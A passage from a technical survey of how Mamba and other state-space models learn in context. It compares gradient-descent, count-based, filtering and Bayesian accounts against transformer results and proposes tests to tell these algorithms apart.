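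Even the base version differs from the regression model. It reads a ten-token window that moves forward one token at a time, and ordinary text has no fixed alternation of inputs and labels. On a recall task with 131,000 tokens, GRIL reached 99.9% and Mamba 99.5%. These results show that the layer can train on ordinary sequence tasks, but they do not test whether it performs gradient descent on them. Tian and colleagues list the dependence on structured prompts as a limitation.

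### Built, restricted or found

| | Layer | Set in advance | Match with one gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zucchet and colleagues | Simplified gated recurrent layer | Products before and after the state; $x$ and $y$ share a token | Loss and polynomial coefficients |
| Jiang and colleagues | Mamba-1's selective SSM alone | Decay and step size; $x$ and $y$ share a token | Proved, with example weights that the fixed decay sets |
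| Tian and colleagues | GRIL | Three-token window that moves by two | Loss and parameters |

Zucchet and colleagues left the most to training, since their layer had to learn decays of 0 and 1 from among all possible values. Their result is the best evidence that a recurrent layer can learn the gradient step without a fixed decay, but their layer is not Mamba. In the Mamba-1 study, the assumptions fixed how the layer forgets, which is what distinguishes Mamba from linear attention, so training only had to find the right projections for keys and queries.

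GRIL's designers built the layer to make the step easy to learn, and they describe their work as "architecture design, rather than a post-hoc explanation" of existing recurrent models. Even the proof in the first version, *State-space models can learn in-context by gradient descent* (Sushma, Tian and colleagues, 2024), concerned an SSM layer with added multiplicative gates at its input and output, although the title suggests a finding about SSMs in general.

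A more direct test would be to train a complete Mamba-2 block on regression prompts with its step sizes and convolution free to change. The last row of its decay mask, multiplied by the step sizes, would then give the weight of each example, and a comparison with the best single gradient step would show whether the block had learned to implement it. The Mamba-2 experiments by Arda and colleagues come closest, but they test which weighting the model favours, not whether its parameters implement a gradient step. Each of their tokens also contains $x_t$, $y_t$ and $x_{t+1}$ together, so the model does not have to assemble each example from separate tokens.

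## Other accounts of in-context learning in Mamba and the step to language models

A gradient step is one way to describe what a recurrent state computes from a prompt. Other researchers start from a task with a known best predictor and test whether a trained layer computes that predictor. Most of this work also uses small models and artificial data. There is less evidence for models trained on text, and it is less direct.

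### Counting transitions

In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi and colleagues trained Mamba-2 models on random Markov chains. In a chain of order $k$, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last $k$ tokens. Every sequence came from a new chain, so the model had to estimate these probabilities from the sequence itself.

The best possible predictor for this task is a smoothed count. Let $n$ be the number of earlier occurrences of the current context, and $n_j$ the number of times token $j$ came next. With two possible tokens, the estimate is

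$$P(j) = \frac{n_j+\beta}{n+2\beta},$$

where $\beta$ depends on how the chains are drawn and equals 1 if all transition probabilities are equally likely. In the sequence 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, another 1 has followed a 1 twice and a 0 has followed it once. With $\beta = 1$, the estimate for another 1 is therefore $3/5$.

A single Mamba-2 layer matched this estimator closely. A one-layer transformer failed, and a two-layer transformer came close but was less accurate.

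For first-order chains, the trained Mamba layers work roughly as follows. The convolution combines each token with its predecessor. The layer then adds to the state the product of a key, which identifies the predecessor, and a value, which identifies the token that followed. The decay factors stay near 1, so the state keeps all the counts. The current token supplies the query, which is nearly perpendicular to the keys of all other predecessors, so it reads out only the counts of tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that a simplified model of this kind, whose last layer divides by a sum instead of applying a softmax, can compute the estimator exactly.

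The convolution is essential here. Mamba failed without it, while a model with the convolution but no gate or activation did as well as the full model. A chain of order $k$ needs a convolution window of $k+1$ tokens, so Mamba's usual window of four should be enough for order 3 in one layer. For chains with two possible tokens, any recurrent model that closely approximates the estimator also needs a state whose size in bits grows at least as fast as $2^k$, whatever the model's depth.

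The decay factor becomes useful when the chain changes. Bondaschi and colleagues inserted a special token at random points and started a new chain after each one. The trained model set $a_t$ to about 0 at these tokens and to about 1 elsewhere, which resets the counts when those from the old chain are no longer useful.

The convolution also helps on real text. On WikiText-103, it lowered the perplexity of a small Mamba-2 from 30.68 to 27.55, compared with a drop from 29.28 to 28.67 for a transformer of the same size. It mattered less in deeper models.

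### Extrapolating a signal

In *HiPPO-Prophecy*, Arangath Joseph, Haefeli and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of in-context learning for continuous signals. It covers SSMs with fixed coefficients, such as S4, but not Mamba. Earlier work had shown how to choose $A$ and $B$ so that the state summarises the signal's past as a weighted sum of simple functions, such as polynomials or waves. Arangath Joseph and colleagues choose the output weights so that the layer estimates the signal's current slope, then extend the signal along that slope. For the signal $t^2$ at $t = 1$, an exact slope and a step of 0.1 give a prediction of 1.2, while the true value is 1.21.

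The paper proves for one version of the method that the error in the slope shrinks as the state grows, and does so faster for smoother signals. Further training from these weights did not improve the results, and training from random output weights gave worse ones. Predictions several steps ahead were unstable. The layer applies the same linear rule to every signal, although the paper presents the method as predicting any dynamical system. A longer prompt gives the layer a better summary of the past but does not change the rule.

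### Filtering a hidden state

Zhang and Xing (2026), in *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces*, study signals with noise. Their tasks are linear systems with a hidden state $z_t$:

$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad x_t = C z_t + v_t.$$

$A$ and $C$ belong to the task, not the layer, and $w_t$ and $v_t$ are noise. The model receives only the observations $x_t$ and must predict the next one. Each prompt comes from a system with new parameters. In this account, the layer's state represents a belief about $z_t$ that each observation updates. Zhang and Xing therefore describe in-context learning as inference rather than optimisation.

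For a system with known parameters, the best estimate comes from the Kalman filter, a classical recursive method:

$$\hat z_t = (A - KCA)\,\hat z_{t-1} + K x_t.$$

The gain $K$ sets how far a new observation moves the estimate. The paper prints $A - KC$ in the bracket, which does not follow from its starting formula. With $A = 0.9$, $C = 1$ and noise of variance 1 in both equations, the gain settles at about 0.60, and the update becomes $\hat z_t = 0.36\,\hat z_{t-1} + 0.60\,x_t$. This recurrence has constant decay, so even a non-selective SSM can run it.

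In the harder case, the system's parameters are unknown. According to Theorem 1, a selective SSM trained on enough systems then converges to the Bayes-optimal prediction as the prompt grows, with the smallest error that statistical theory allows. The theorem assumes that the model is expressive enough and that training finds a global optimum. Under those assumptions, the main step of the proof would apply to a transformer too, because the posterior mean minimises the expected squared error for any architecture. The part specific to SSMs is less secure because it lets the gates depend on the step number, while the layer as defined computes them from the current observation alone.

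Theorem 2 gives a case where the account predicts behaviour different from that of a gradient step. When the observation noise is strongly correlated over time, neighbouring observations contain almost the same error, so averaging them removes little of it. A Bayesian filter can track the noise as a second hidden variable. Zhang and Xing conclude that the filter's advantage over a predictor that assumes independent noise grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

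However, the predictor that represents gradient descent in this theorem is a shrunken average of all past observations. In these systems $z_t$ keeps returning to zero, so a long average tends to zero and does not track the current state, even when the noise is uncorrelated. The gradient step in the earlier sections uses pairs of inputs and labels. If those pairs were consecutive observations, it could at least learn how each observation depends on the last. The theorem therefore separates filtering from averaging, but does not separate it from gradient descent in general.

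The experiments have a similar limitation. A small selective SSM came close to the Bayesian optimum on prompts of 32 observations, while a linear-attention layer levelled off at a higher error. But the linear-attention layer had no position information and only one observation per token, so it could not pair neighbouring observations. The paper describes a test with correlated noise but gives no results for it.

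In *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning*, Oh, Huang and Suzuki (2025) study labels that depend nonlinearly on a single direction in the input. They prove that a simplified Mamba can learn such targets from fewer examples than a known bound requires for methods that use labels only through averages of the label times a function of the input. The kind of gradient step described so far, which sums $y_ix_i$, is such a method, so Mamba must use the labels in another way here. The paper identifies the gating as a key factor. Its analysis assumes that forgetting is negligible.

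### Mamba and transformers on the same tasks

Behavioural comparisons began soon after Mamba's release. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park and colleagues trained models of similar size from scratch on each of several tasks.

| Task | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression in 20 dimensions | On par | On par |
| Regression, 90% of examples replaced by one fixed dummy | Better | Worse |
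| Regression, half of examples replaced by varying dummies | Worse | Better |
| Decision trees | Worse | Better |
| Sparse parity | Solved with 2 layers | No better than guessing with 24 layers |
| Recall of vectors from 32 key-value pairs | Failed | Nearly exact |
| Strings from random formal languages, 15 training epochs | 69.4% | 92.6% |
| The same, 120 epochs | 87.8% | 98.9% |

In sparse parity, the label depends on whether two of ten bits are equal, and the model must work out which two from the examples. This differs from tracking the parity of a long string, which Mamba-2 cannot do. Hybrids of Mamba and attention solved both sparse parity and vector recall, and reached at least 99.8% on the formal languages.

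Replacing Mamba's selective SSM with a non-selective one made little difference on linear regression. This fits the earlier point that selection is needed only in a single layer with no other way to multiply labels by inputs.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (*Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?*, 2024) made regression harder by giving the inputs much more variance in some directions than in others, with new random directions for each prompt. Mamba and a transformer, both trained on prompts of up to 40 examples, nearly matched exact least squares up to that length. On longer prompts, all three Mamba runs deteriorated substantially, while two of the three transformer runs barely did.

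They also read out a prediction after each layer, correcting only its scale and offset. In both models the error fell steadily from layer to layer, which they interpret as iterative optimisation. Mamba's 24 layers did better than 24 steps of gradient descent, even with the best step size for each task, and better than a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs. With 160 examples, Mamba's predictions were good in the middle layers but got worse in the later ones.

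In a 2026 comparison, Arda and colleagues isolated the source of such differences. They first trained one-layer models on two filtering tasks. When the ideal predictor weighted all examples equally, Mamba-2's total excess error was 1.9 times the transformer's. When the ideal weights decayed exponentially, the transformer's was 4.3 times Mamba-2's. Both gaps largely closed when training started from parameters that favoured the other kind of weighting. Both architectures can therefore represent either solution well, but ordinary training tends to lead them to different ones.

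Two further tasks separate labels from their inputs. In the first, each label arrives 16 steps after its input. Even with two layers, Mamba-2 performed poorly until its convolution spanned 17 tokens. With that convolution, the smallest successful Mamba-2 needed less than a fifth of the memory of the smallest successful transformer.

In the second task, a key identifies the earlier input that a label belongs to. As the number of keys rose from 8 to 128, the width the transformer needed stayed between 10 and 24, while the width Mamba-2 needed rose rapidly. Arda and colleagues prove that softmax attention needs a width proportional to the logarithm of the number of keys, whereas an SSM with selective transitions in its first layer needs a width nearly proportional to the number of keys. Transformers without softmax failed, so a model needs a sharp way to select among tokens even if it keeps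 all of them.

### Models trained on text

Pretrained Mamba models can learn from examples in a prompt. Grazzi and colleagues tested models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 27 language tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, with five examples per task. The largest Mamba model did about as well as the transformer GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) compared the internals of seven pretrained models with about one billion parameters: three transformers, Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and two hybrids, Zamba2 and Hymba. All seven could learn from examples with systematically swapped labels, a rule they are unlikely to have learned in pretraining.

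To study the mechanism, the researchers averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task. This average is called a function vector. In transformers, adding it while the model processes a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. On tasks that retrieve facts, this had little effect in Mamba-2, and in the hybrids most of the benefit came from the attention heads. The researchers speculate that Mamba-2 learns in context by another mechanism. They treat a whole Mamba-1 layer as one head but divide each Mamba-2 layer into many, which makes the two models' results hard to compare. A function vector captures the result of reading the examples, not the procedure, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models learn from them by gradient descent.

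Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs*, examined the states of Qwen3-Next, a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and softmax attention. They measured the effective rank of each head's state, which is the number of independent directions with non-negligible content. The rank stayed low in some heads and rose towards the maximum of 128 in others. Each head stayed in the same group whether the input was ordinary text, code or mathematics.

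Removing low-rank heads reduced accuracy far more than removing high-rank ones. In the Instruct version, accuracy on retrieving a hidden fact fell from 93.8% to 46.9% without the low-rank heads and to 90.6% without the high-rank ones. The Thinking version's accuracy fell more without its high-rank heads, from 90.6% to 62.5%. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/32 to within rounding, which suggests that each test had only 32 questions, so the drop from 93.8% to 90.6% may be a single question.

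The rank of the state is weak evidence about which learning rule a model uses. Linear attention and the delta rule both add at most one direction per token, so the rank has the same upper limit under both. A gradient step on scalar labels produces a state of rank one, but so does any head whose values all lie along one line. Sun and colleagues did not test Mamba.

No study found so far looks for gradient-like updates in a pretrained Mamba or hybrid model. The question is open even for transformers. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that pretraining on text need not produce weights that implement gradient descent, even if such weights exist. They also object that the constructed matrices are almost entirely zeros, unlike those of the transformer LLaMA-7B. This objection is weaker, since a change of coordinates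 can fill in the zeros without changing the computation.

In their main test, they gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples in ten different orders. Its predictions changed with the order, whereas gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. However, they compared the model with fine-tuning of its own weights, not with a regression inside a layer. For Mamba-2, a dependence on order would not be evidence against a gradient step, because the decay already weights examples by position.

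### Why matching predictions cannot identify the algorithm

The smoothed count is a predictor with several correct descriptions. If each token is represented by a vector with a single 1, the table of transition counts is the sum of next-token vectors times previous-token vectors, which is what one gradient step from zero on the squared error produces. Adding $\beta$ to each count and dividing by the smoothed total gives the exact minimiser of that squared error with a penalty for moving away from equal probabilities. The result is also the Bayesian posterior mean, so even a perfect match would not favour one of these descriptions over the others.

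Linear regression has a similar problem. If one gradient step is the best a layer can do, as Mahankali and colleagues proved for linear attention, any successfully trained layer will match the loss of that step. The match then confirms that training reached the optimum for that kind of layer.

Different prompts can distinguish the candidate methods. Here we compare the weights that four methods infer from prompts of two noiseless examples each, when the true weights are $(2, 3)$. The first prompt has the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the second has $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The gradient step uses a learning rate of 1, the decayed sum halves the state between the examples, and the delta rule fully corrects each error.

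| Method | Perpendicular inputs | Overlapping inputs | Overlapping, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step, equal weights | (2, 3) | (7, 5) | (7, 5) |
| Decayed sum | (1, 3) | (6, 5) | (4.5, 2.5) |
| Delta rule | (2, 3) | (3.5, 1.5) | (2, 2.5) |
| Least squares | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |

Three of the methods give the same result on the perpendicular inputs, but all four give different results when the inputs overlap. Querying a trained model with $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ would show the weights it inferred.

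Varying the input covariance extends this test to longer prompts. A single gradient step with a fixed preconditioner cannot correct for a covariance that changes from prompt to prompt. Grazzi and colleagues' 24-layer Mamba nearly matched least squares when the covariance varied this way, so it must do more than one preconditioned step. It could still use several gradient steps or another iterative method.

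Reordering the examples can then show how the model weights them. If the model computes a decayed sum, the effect of moving an example should be predictable from the decay mask and step sizes, which can be read from the layer. The measurement has to be repeated over several training runs, since Arda and colleagues found that initialisation alone can change the weighting.

Editing the state tests the mechanism more directly. The test is informative across layers, since the architecture already determines that an edit decays within one Mamba-2 layer. If later layers work on residuals, then changing an early layer's state so that it predicts a larger label should make later layers write a correspondingly smaller one. The knockout studies removed connections between tokens and did not measure this kind of correction.

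In a regression prompt, the experimenter knows the inputs, the labels and the loss. To apply these tests to a model trained on text, researchers would first have to find which internal vectors, if any, play those roles.
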